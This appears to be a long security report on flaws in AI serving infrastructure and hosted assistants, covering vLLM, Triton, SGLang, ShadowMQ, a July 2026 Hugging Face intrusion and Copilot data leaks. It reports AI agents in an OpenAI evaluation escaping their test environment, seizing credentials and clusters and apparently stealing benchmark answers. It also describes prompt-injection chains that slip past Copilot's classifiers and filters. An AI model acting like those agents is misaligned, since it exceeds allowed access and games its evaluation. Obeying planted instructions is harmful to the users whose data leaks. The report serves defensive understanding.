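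The key check was also flawed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) reports that an outside audit found a way to use vLLM's protected addresses without the key. This affected versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, including every version with the video flaw. The entry dates from June 2026, so attackers may not have known about the problem in February, but even an operator who had closed the "invocations" address would have been relying on a faulty check.

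A proxy that forwards only requests to approved addresses would have kept strangers away from "invocations", but a customer with a valid key could still have attacked through the ordinary chat address, which also accepted video links. Restricting media links to named domains blocks links to the attacker's own server, but a malicious video uploaded to a permitted site would still reach the decoder. Limits on file size would not have helped, because a frame of 150 by 64 pixels is tiny. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* suggests that operators who cannot update should stop offering the video model.

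### The repair, and the leak that came back

vLLM's developers repaired both halves of the chain in version 0.14.1. They removed memory addresses from error messages and moved to a corrected version of OpenCV.

The decoder flaw had been public since 9 September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM advisory of 2 February 2026. CISA noted on 10 September that a proof of concept existed. FFmpeg 8.0 did not have the flaw, but installing it would not have protected vLLM, because OpenCV would still have used its own bundled, older copy. Someone had to recognise that the decoder flaw also affected vLLM.

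The address leak returned through new parts of vLLM. On 9 January, the developers had written a function that cleans error messages and applied it to requests in OpenAI's format. Six days later, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), they added support for requests in the format of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The new code caught errors itself and sent them to the client without cleaning them. The same flaw appeared in a function that counts tokens in March and in a live speech service in May. The researcher Kai Aizen reported all of these flaws and supplied a proof of concept. The leak was still present in version 0.23.0.

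On a server with the corrected OpenCV, an attacker could no longer combine the leak with the old overflow. But the leaked address would be just as useful with any other memory flaw in the same process, and inference servers have had several.

The advisory explains the attack on video models in detail but mentions no victims. CISA recorded no exploitation in an assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). The assessment dates from 3 February, one day after publication, so it is weak evidence about later attacks.

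### NVIDIA Triton gave away a name

Six months earlier, NVIDIA had fixed a similar chain in its inference server, Triton. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it in Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python, and described it in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*. One process in the backend receives requests and another runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write, because this is faster than sending copies. The region has a private name ending in 32 hexadecimal digits, which an outsider could not realistically guess.

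The attack had three steps:

- The attacker sends a very large request. The region cannot grow enough to hold it, and Triton returns an error message that contains the region's full name.
- The attacker registers that name with Triton as their own shared memory. Triton offers this feature so that clients can exchange large inputs and outputs quickly, but it did not check whether a region belonged to the client or to Triton itself. Ordinary requests can now read and write the private region.
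- The attacker changes the addresses and internal messages stored there. The Python backend relies on them, so the changes can make it access memory outside the region and eventually run the attacker's code.

Wiz outlined several ways to complete the last step but withheld the details. Its account therefore establishes the leak and the access to private memory more firmly than the full takeover, which Wiz says the chain could allow.

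Each of the three CVE entries covers a different part of the chain. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23320* covers the leak caused by a very large request. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) covers writing outside the permitted memory (severity 8.1), and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025) covers reading outside it (severity 5.9). Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fixed version, 25.07, on 4 August. Particle.news' *NVIDIA Releases Triton Server Version 25.07 to Patch Critical Python-Backend Flaws* reported no evidence of attacks at that time.

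In both Triton and vLLM, an error message meant for programmers revealed to an attacker a secret that protected the rest of the server. Triton's leak was more complete because it left the attacker nothing to guess. The next step was also easier in Triton because the attacker could reach the private memory through a documented feature, whereas the vLLM attack needed a malformed file.

In September, after the August update, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) described another flaw that let an attacker find and corrupt the Python backend's shared memory. The stated result this time was a crash. Some of Triton's flaws could be exploited without a chain. An alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists one from August 2025 in which crafted web requests could overflow the stack, another region of memory, and rates it 9.8.

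### A prompt made of numbers

An attacker could also corrupt vLLM's memory with the prompt itself, by exploiting CVE-2025-62164. This flaw was in a feature that lets clients send vLLM embeddings, the numerical form of a prompt, instead of text. eSecurity Planet's *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* explains that the feature lets advanced applications compute the embeddings themselves.

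The numbers arrive as a tensor, a grid that may have many dimensions. If most of the grid is zeros, the client can send a sparse tensor, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. To rebuild the full grid, the server reserves memory for it and writes each value at its listed position. Suppose the grid has 100 places and the list puts a value at position 5,000. If the program doesn't check the position and reject the list, it writes the value into memory that belongs to something else.

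vLLM relied for this work on PyTorch, a library for numerical computing. According to OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE*, PyTorch 2.8.0 no longer checked the positions in sparse tensors by default, and vLLM did not turn the check back on. An attacker could therefore crash the server and might be able to run code on it. Compared with the video decoder's overflow, which always begins at the end of a buffer, this kind of flaw can give an attacker more choice over where the data lands.

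MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) gives a severity of 8.8 and assumes the attacker has an ordinary user's access, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the route as reachable without authentication. Both can be right, because the operator decides whether vLLM requires a key. Only versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 had the flaw. The advisory describes code execution only as possible. On 24 November 2025, three days after the record appeared, CISA recorded no exploitation.

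This problem also needed a second fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) reports that the first fix only turned the feature off by default. Until version 0.13.0, vLLM still lacked the check for embeddings of images and other media, so operators who turned the feature on remained exposed.

By 2026 vLLM checked the positions, but MITRE's *vLLM* (2026) describes a way around the check (CVE-2026-73557). PyTorch has one switch for the check, which applies to the whole process. Before loading an embedding, vLLM saved the switch's current setting and turned the check on, then restored the earlier setting afterwards. If a request contained several embeddings, vLLM loaded them at the same time, and finishing one could turn off the check while another was still loading. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.26.0 in the summer of 2026. The record rates it at 6.3 and lists only a limited effect on availability.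 It also includes CISA's finding of no exploitation, dated 13 August, the day of publication.

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in several servers

When a model runs on several machines, the inference server also has to interpret messages from its own parts. Developers often assume that only trusted programs can send these messages, and several projects interpreted them with a method that is safe only if that is true.

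In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, a software security company, examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a library that programs use to communicate, and decoded them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle can contain instructions to call functions, and Python is designed to run them as it loads the data, so an attack requires no buffer overflow or failed check. Llama Stack did not verify who had sent a message, so anyone who could connect to the right port could run code on the server.

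Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the researchers then found nearly identical code in other inference software, a pattern they named ShadowMQ. The table shows how each project had responded by November 2025.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
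| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a cryptographic check of the sender in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format, in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete repairs |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Made no repair |

The flaw spread partly through copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's examples do not establish that vLLM copied from Meta, although The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls Meta's flaw the root cause. Meta's was the first case the researchers found. Two teams could easily have made the same mistake independently, because ZeroMQ's Python library has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

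Copied code makes fixes harder to distribute. When vLLM's developers changed their engine, the copy in SGLang stayed the same. A scanner that looks for outdated versions of vLLM would not normally detect a few vLLM files inside another project. By contrast, vLLM's developers could get the OpenCV fix by upgrading the library.

An ordinary chat user normally cannot send messages to these internal ports. An attacker needs either a server whose operator has left the ports open to the internet or control of another machine on the same network. Someone who had taken over one vLLM machine with a malicious video might therefore use such a flaw to reach the next. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable AI servers. The researchers recorded demonstrations of code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Modular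 Max, but reported no real attacks that used the pattern.

### Each new kind of input needs another parser

A text-only server needs relatively few parsers because it only has to interpret the web request and split the text into tokens. To accept a video link, the server must also download a file, open the container that holds the pictures and sound, and decode each frame. vLLM leaves this decoding to OpenCV and FFmpeg, which select a decoder based on the file. FFmpeg supports many formats, so an attacker can pick the weakest decoder available, even one for a format that the service's real customers never use.

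Media files also contain descriptions of their own contents, which can be false. The malicious video misstates which data belongs in which buffer, and a sparse tensor can list positions that don't exist. An audio recording's length is its number of samples divided by the number played per second, so a falsely high rate makes the recording appear shorter than it is. vLLM's guide warns that such a file could pass a duration limit and still fill several gigabytes of memory, and the server now also limits the decoded size.

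A server can also fail after decoding, when it prepares the data for a particular model. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes a crafted one-pixel image that crashed vLLM when it was serving models built on Idefics3, a model that interprets images. The code for that model produced a grid of the wrong dimensions, and nothing handled the resulting error. The flaw let an attacker crash the server but not run code on it, and on 12 January 2026 CISA recorded no exploitation. The developers fixed it in version 0.12.0.

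New request formats cause a different problem by adding routes to functions the server already has. The "invocations" address accepted the same videos as the main chat address but did not check the key. The Anthropic format accepted the same images as the OpenAI format but did not clean the error messages. The tool-call parser behind CVE-2025-9141 was also added for a single format. Developers have to apply every safeguard again on each new route, and missing one can leave the server open to attack. Aizen recommends cleaning all outgoing error messages in one place that every response must pass through, so that a developer who adds a format can't forget to do it.

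Operators can avoid some of this exposure. If their customers only send text, they can run a text model, which the video flaw does not affect. vLLM's developers have also begun to switch off features that few clients need. The server now rejects requests to change how it loads or samples images, audio and video, unless the operator has declared all clients trustworthy.

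## Hugging Face, July 2026: a crafted dataset that ran code in production

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose website is where much of the machine learning community shares models and data. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, and there were roughly 700 of them, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The agents uploaded crafted datasets to the site, and a program on one of the company's production servers ran the agents' code when it opened them. The agents then stole credentials and took control of several internal clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together.

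Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, during the investigation. Its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and corrected some details. Schneier (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators worked from the platform's own logs and from logs that the agents had left on an outside server they were using as a base.

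*Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, reports 17,613 recovered actions by the agents. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The true total may be higher, and the count includes actions the agents took before they reached Hugging Face.

### Why the platform opens strangers' files

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of datasets, according to DuckDB (2026), the team behind a database program that can read them remotely. Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets itself so that people choosing among them can look at a few rows without first downloading many gigabytes. A background program called a worker reads the files and converts them to a standard form. A dataset service lets visitors browse the rows, search them or request them through a programming interface.

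Publishers store data in many formats and sometimes spread it over many files. The loader, the part of the worker that reads the data, follows the publisher's configuration, which specifies what to open and how. This saves Hugging Face from writing a new program for each dataset, but it also lets a stranger direct part of what the worker does, so the agents didn't have to trick an employee into opening anything.

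Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, describes both of the attackers' entry points as convenience features. He argues that a service processing outside data needs the same controls as a CI runner, a server that automatically builds and tests code. Operators of a CI runner know that it will run code they have not read, so they have a reason to isolate it. That risk is easier to overlook in a program that is only supposed to read tables.

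### A data file that pointed to the server's own files

The agents first tried to use server-side request forgery to make the worker fetch temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service. Elastic, a security software company, reports that these attempts failed because the dataset service allowed only listed web addresses. The agents then turned to files on the worker's disk.

They used HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file normally contains a description of the data and the data itself. A feature called external raw storage lets it leave the data in a separate file and record only that file's location. A laboratory might use this to describe a huge instrument recording without copying it. When a program opens the HDF5 file, the HDF5 library follows the recorded path and returns whatever bytes are there as the dataset's values.

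The agents uploaded valid HDF5 files in which the path led to files on Hugging Face's worker. The worker read those local files, and the dataset service returned their contents through its programming interface as ordinary data. *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026) identifies one of them as the file where Linux lists a program's environment variables, the same kind of settings that exposed MathGPT's key. The agents obtained secrets, access tokens and the worker's source code this way.

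Heber, director of the HDF Group, which maintains the format, points out that the library behaved as documented and ran no code from the attackers. Hugging Face's July disclosure had described both entry points as ways to execute code, but the timeline more precisely classifies the HDF5 flaw as one that disclosed files.

The attack resembles server-side request forgery, except that the server reads a file from its own disk. Hugging Face had restricted the loader to a list of permitted web addresses, but that restriction did not cover paths on the disk.

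### A template that ran code

The same loader had a template injection flaw. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary by an Italian IT company, traces the flaw to the loader's use of fsspec, a Python library for reading files from many kinds of storage. A publisher whose dataset is split into thousands of pieces can give fsspec a list of their addresses. If the addresses share a long prefix, the list can define the prefix once and use a template to insert it into each address.

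A program called Jinja2 fills in such templates and evaluates any expressions in them. Unless the developer turns on a restricted mode, an expression can start from a harmless object and follow its internal links to the Python functions that run arbitrary code. The agents put an expression like this in a dataset's configuration, and the worker evaluated it.

They used this flaw after the HDF5 one. The stolen source code may have helped them find it by showing them how the loader handled a configuration, but they could have exploited it without that leak. The video attack on vLLM, by contrast, needed a leaked memory address to have a realistic chance of working. Both of the loader's flaws were conventional, since no language model on Hugging Face's side was involved.

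### From one worker to the internal clusters

The agents' code now ran inside a container on a production machine, with the worker's permissions, but the agents still needed a way to send it commands and collect the results. Some results came back through Hugging Face's programming interface, and others through public datasets that the agents had created to receive them. According to noze, the agents also used more than a hundred single-use addresses at a public service for capturing web requests. A filter that blocks disreputable sites would have stopped little of this traffic.

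The table shows how noze divides the recovered actions by day.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking around |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over machines and clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

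The loader had blocked requests to the cloud metadata service, but code running on the worker could contact the service directly because its connections were not checked against the list of permitted addresses. The service supplied the machine's own credentials, which the agents used to pose as the machine and request tokens for other programs in the cluster.

By 19:53 on 11 July, they had started a container that could read and write the host machine's whole disk, which gave them full control of the machine. They then used eleven machines to run programs that restarted themselves if they stopped. At 21:23, they used a key they had found to connect a captured machine to the company's private network. At 22:43, they used one stolen credential to become administrators of several internal clusters.

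That credential belonged to a connector that several clusters shared. Somebody had mistakenly placed its account in the group with the most powerful permissions. According to noze, this kind of error does more than the code flaws to turn a compromise into a serious incident. A worker that converts datasets doesn't need to administer clusters. If the credentials within its reach had carried narrower permissions, the same template injection would have given the agents much less access.

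The agents also found a key that the company used to sign identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens instead of stealing them. On 12 July they used the private network to reach 181 devices, and they gained permission to change source code. They opened a pull request (a proposed code change), apparently to see how the company's automatic build system would respond.

Some internal defences worked. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. However, the agents still read one stored secret that contained 136 keys.

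Several of the company's security tools produced warnings during the attack. According to noze, the warnings were not given high enough priority, and nothing connected them while the agents were at work. Hugging Face says an AI system that sorts its security alerts eventually connected the warnings. The security team then cut the agents' network access on 13 July.

### What the agents reached

The agents accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI systems find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was evaluating the agents on ExploitGym, and Hugging Face believes they broke in to steal the answers. The agents also read records tied to searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets, on its published software packages, or on Spaces, its service for hosting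 customers' applications.

Dubach warns that the figure of five datasets is easy to misread because it covers only customer content. The agents had also entered an internal database, production clusters and some source code repositories. noze adds that they read the database without changing it, and that network records rule out a bulk copy. The loss of customer data was probably small in large part because of what the agents were looking for. An attacker with the same administrator rights who wanted private models might have taken far more.

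The permission to change source code could have had the widest consequences, because a hidden change could have spread to the machines of the many organisations that install Hugging Face's software. The company's review found no unauthorised changes to its code or build procedures, and the published packages matched their expected digital fingerprints.

These findings come mainly from Hugging Face's own investigation, for which it hired outside forensic specialists. When the timeline appeared, noze noted that no independent party had confirmed it. OpenAI later confirmed in a technical report that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a separate inquiry described by InfoQ, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. This is good evidence about the attackers but weaker evidence about what they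 did or did not touch at Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face closed both routes through the loader, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to do the same with their access tokens. The company also tightened its rules on which containers its clusters will start. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day.

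The HDF5 repair changed how Hugging Face's software handles external references. It left the HDF5 library unchanged, so other services that accept HDF5 files may still be exposed. Heber advises them to reject external storage unless they need it, and to give the program that reads the files as little disk access as possible. Other features of the format call for the same caution, including plugins loaded on demand and links to other files. The HDF Group wants to define a profile for untrusted files that would deny access to outside resources by default.

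According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked containers throughout the cluster from contacting the cloud metadata service. This may prove more useful than the loader repairs, because a loader that supports many formats is likely to have other flaws, and the block will still make it harder for an attacker who exploits one to get the machine's credentials.

### What depended on the attackers being AI

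On Saturday 11 July, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds over the whole day. A human team could run automated scripts that fast, but it would struggle to choose new steps at that rate in response to what it found.

Elastic notes that such agents can try many variations with little effort, so a failed attempt, like those on the metadata service, hardly slows them down. But the agents in this intrusion repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left encryption keys where investigators could find them. A careful person could have followed the same route in far fewer than 17,613 actions, and might have been harder to notice.

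The volume also made the investigation harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and says this cut days of work to hours. The agents had also encoded their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets investigators eventually recovered.

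None of the flaws required an AI attacker. External storage is a documented feature of HDF5, template injection is an old web attack, and penetration testers routinely look for metadata services and accounts with too many permissions. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the attack very sophisticated, which is fair for the campaign as a whole, though most of the individual steps were familiar. Hugging Face concluded, as quoted by noze, that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

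### Wiz took a similar route in 2024

Human researchers at Wiz had already shown in 2024 that an attacker could reach Hugging Face's internal credentials by uploading a model. They examined a feature that let visitors try out models on the website. Anyone could upload a model, and Hugging Face would load it on its own machines. Many models were in pickle, the unsafe format also involved in the ShadowMQ flaws. Hugging Face scanned these files and labelled the dangerous ones, but still ran them.

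The researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, an older language model, so that loading it would run their code. They uploaded it as a private model, sent it a request, and gained control of the container it was running in. They then made a more convenient version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran messages containing a secret keyword as commands.

From the container, Wiz's researchers contacted the cloud metadata service and obtained the machine's identity, much as the agents would two years later. To use it, they needed the cluster's name. After a few wrong guesses, they found that the identity also let them look up the labels on the company's machines, one of which contained the name. They could then list everything running in the cluster and read some of its secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' models.

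Spaces had a different weakness. A customer who hosts an application there supplies a file with instructions for building it. The finished application ran in a well-restricted environment, so the researchers ran their commands during the build instead. From there, they could reach an internal store of many customers' finished applications and overwrite any of them. A malicious customer could have replaced someone else's application with a harmful one.

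Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It had tightened the separation between the areas where models run and the rest of its systems, and had started using Wiz's tools to monitor its cloud configuration. It decided against banning pickle because so many people still used it. Instead, it kept scanning and labelling the files and promoted Safetensors, a safer format that one of its engineers had developed.

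Wiz had recommended stopping containers from reaching the metadata service, but noze reports that Hugging Face blocked this access across the whole cluster only after the 2026 intrusion. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier fix closed the route Wiz had demonstrated, through the machines that ran models, but left the same weakness on the machines that processed datasets.

Replicate, another platform that runs customers' models, had a comparable problem. It accepts models as containers that include the software they need. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how a malicious container could run code there. According to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, which summarises Replicate's account, model containers shared a network with other programs whose traffic was not encrypted, so a malicious model could have accessed sensitive data. Wiz reported the flaw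 in January 2024, and within 24 hours Replicate had encrypted all internal traffic and removed some of the containers' network privileges.

The following year, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) showed in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* that a malicious container could escape onto its host machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean. The flaws they reported included one in NVIDIA's software (CVE-2024-0132), which NVIDIA has since fixed. They advise platforms not to rely on containers alone. Containers on the same machine normally share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let code escape from any of them. A virtual machine has its own copy, so an attacker has to break through another barrier.

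### SGLang: a model file with a harmful template

Attackers can also use a crafted model against an organisation that downloads it to run on its own servers. Besides their weights, many models include a chat template, which sets out how to arrange the system prompt and the conversation before the model reads them. Different models expect different arrangements, so it makes sense to distribute the template with the model.

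SGLang evaluated these templates with Jinja2, the same program as in the Hugging Face attack, and also without its restricted mode. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the problem on 20 April 2026 as CVE-2026-5760. The attack has three steps:

- The attacker publishes a model file with a harmful chat template. The template includes a phrase that makes SGLang use the vulnerable code.
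- An operator downloads the model and loads it in SGLang.
- Someone sends a request to SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by how relevant they are to a query. SGLang evaluates the template and runs the attacker's Python code.

CERT/CC recommended turning on Jinja2's restricted mode, but SGLang's developers sent it neither a reply nor a fix before publication. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that the developers fixed the flaw later. A CISA assessment from the day of publication, reproduced in GCVE (2026), records a proof of concept.

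The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, but an attacker can use it to break into a server only after the server's operator chooses the malicious model. The risk is much lower than the score indicates for an organisation that loads only models from publishers it trusts, and higher for a platform that loads whatever its customers upload.

SGLang's developers could have learned from similar problems in other packages for running models. The Hacker News (2026) cites a critical flaw of the same class in llama_cpp_python, which was disclosed in 2024 and then fixed. vLLM's developers dealt with the same kind of exposure in late 2025.

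Replacing pickle with a safer format for weights would not have prevented the SGLang attack, because the harmful code was in the template. VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* reports that a crafted configuration file could also make Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library for running models, load and run an attacker's code without the usual warning. The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in March 2026.

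Model weights are still a risk too. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in another Hugging Face library that let a crafted checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, run code. Someone has to open the malicious file for this attack to work, but on a platform that opens uploads automatically, the attacker would not have to persuade anyone to do so.

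## Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT: flaws in hosted assistants

An organisation that runs SGLang can at least refuse to load a stranger's model. A customer of Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT has fewer such choices, because the vendor picks the software, runs the servers and decides when to repair them. Researchers have found crafted inputs that worked against both services. Press reports often describe the results in much the same way, as a breach of the assistant or its back end, but they cover three different outcomes:

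- Reading one user's data: the attacker obtains emails, files or chats that the victim is allowed to read, without necessarily running anything on the vendor's machines.
- Controlling a disposable sandbox: the attacker runs programs of their choice in a temporary environment that the service created for one conversation.
- Controlling shared infrastructure: the attacker takes over machines, databases or credentials that serve many customers.

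A more technical break-in is not always more harmful, since one executive's mailbox may be worth far more to an attacker than full control of an empty sandbox.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot read on the user's behalf

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's workplace applications, including Word, Outlook and Teams. It had more than 30 million paid subscriptions by mid-2026, according to The Information's *New Microsoft Copilot Security Flaws Show How AI Can Leak Customer Secrets*. Before answering a question, Copilot searches the emails, files, internal websites and chats that the user has permission to read, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but it may add text to the prompt from an email sent by an outsider.

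Researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a way to exploit this in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Aim's own account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Suppose an outsider emails an employee what looks like a guide to office procedures. A week later, the employee asks Copilot how to apply for parental leave. Copilot's search finds the email and adds it to the prompt along with the firm's real policies. The email instructs the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into the web address of an image. When Copilot displays its answer, the employee's browser requests the image and so sends the information to the attacker.

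This way of leaking data was already well known, and Microsoft had several safeguards against it. The researchers got past four of them:

- A classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, checked incoming text. The email never mentioned an AI and read like instructions to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link.
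- The browser would load images only from a list of approved domains. One of them belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.
- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The email told it not to, supposedly for compliance reasons.

The researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but the victim does have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers sent one long email with sections on many subjects that an employee might ask about. In the more technical accounts, by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, the attack begins with the user's request. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that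 Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, which might suggest that the attack begins as soon as the email arrives.

An attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's prompt at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had retrieved. But the attacker couldn't change the instructions after sending the email, so they couldn't read one result and then ask for a particular file.

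EchoLeak crossed the boundary between text from outside an organisation and data from inside it. Copilot was allowed to read both for the employee, so file permissions did not block the attack. Reddy and Gujral describe the result as full privilege escalation, meaning that the attacker gained rights they should not have had. This is true of the data, since an outsider could obtain what only an insider should see, but not of Microsoft's machines, on which the attacker ran no programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a severity of 9.3, not far below the 9.8 for the vLLM video flaw, which let an attacker take over the server.

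Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month. It told Goldman that customers were unaffected and had nothing to install, and Aim knew of no victims. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft began removing some links and embedded images from outside content before the model received it. Microsoft also reportedly gave organisations a way to keep outside emails out of Copilot's prompts in some situations. This is a much stronger measure than another filter, but Copilot then can't summarise outside emails, such as a customer's complaint.

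### Further leaks in 2026

Researchers kept finding ways to get data out of Copilot. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded a flaw known as SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). According to an account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, the victim had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox, calendar and other work content. This time the results reached the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, an approved site whose image search would fetch an address the attacker chose. Replacing one approved service had evidently left at least one other that could pass data to an attacker.

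On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more attacks under the name ReLeak. Each began with an email that the victim did not have to open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data left through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another and code in the third. The block on outbound sandbox traffic described in Microsoft's documentation did not stop the data from leaving. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

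ReLeak was the work of researchers, and Cato knows of no one else who used it. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a campaign that aims to steal data from victims, which makes it sound like a series of real attacks. Microsoft says it affected no customers, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), which also quotes the research team's complaint that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Researchers look for flaws and publish only their successes, so these cases can't show how often an attack on Copilot would work. They do show that Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak left other routes for the same kind of theft.

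A page hosted by the United Nations University describes another flaw, CoSnitch, that could let an attacker use a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's memory, which stores information about a user between sessions. If the user asked Copilot to summarise the web page, it saved the attacker's instructions. Changing the user's password did not remove them, and they could influence Copilot's answers in later conversations until the user cleared the memory.

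### Root access that gained nothing

In April 2025, Microsoft gave Copilot a sandbox where it could run Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Researchers at the cybersecurity company Eye Security soon gained root access to the sandbox, which gave them the rights of its most powerful account. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes how they did it.

Getting Copilot to run commands was fairly easy, though it sometimes refused and explained the command instead. The researchers' code first ran under an ordinary account with few rights. But a program running as root regularly started a helper program, and it looked for the helper first in a folder that the ordinary account could change. The researchers put their own program there under the helper's name, and the system ran it as root.

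They then searched the parts of the sandbox that had been closed to them, but Bernard said they had gained "absolutely nothing." The root account's folder was empty, and they found no interesting logs. The sandbox blocked outgoing connections, and Microsoft had patched every known method of escaping from the container.

Microsoft already intended Copilot's users to be able to run code in the sandbox, and root access only gave the researchers control over the rest of the same temporary container. Microsoft had not put other users' files or Copilot's own credentials in the container, so root access didn't expose them. MathGPT, by contrast, had run model-written code where its secret key was accessible, so an attacker could steal the key without special rights.

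Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate, which was too low for a reward. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Copilot Rooted to Gain Unauthorized Root Access to its Backend System* called it critical and warned that attackers might reach sensitive data. Bernard's account supports Microsoft's lower rating. The same researchers did get into an internal control panel from which they could administer Copilot and 21 other Microsoft services. The flaw would have been far more serious if it had given them that access, but they got in by abusing Entra, Microsoft's login system, without using the sandbox.

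### ChatMate: from a Word document to a live connection

A year later, Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of a data security company, did find a way out of the sandbox. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, published the work on 6 August 2026. In the complete attack, an outsider could hold a conversation with the victim's Copilot:

1. The attacker sends the victim a Word document that looks like routine business but contains hidden instructions. The victim uploads it to Copilot and asks for help filling it in.
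2. The instructions make Copilot run a program in its sandbox. Copilot has a safety layer that refuses suspicious code, so the attacker disguises the program as an ordinary computing task.
3. The program exploits a flaw in the machine that hosts the sandbox and gains root access to it.
4. The host machine connects to the attacker over the internet.
5. The attacker types a prompt. It travels through the host to the sandbox, where Copilot receives it as the output of the program. The document has told Copilot to treat that output as instructions, so Copilot carries them out with the victim's access and sends back the answer.

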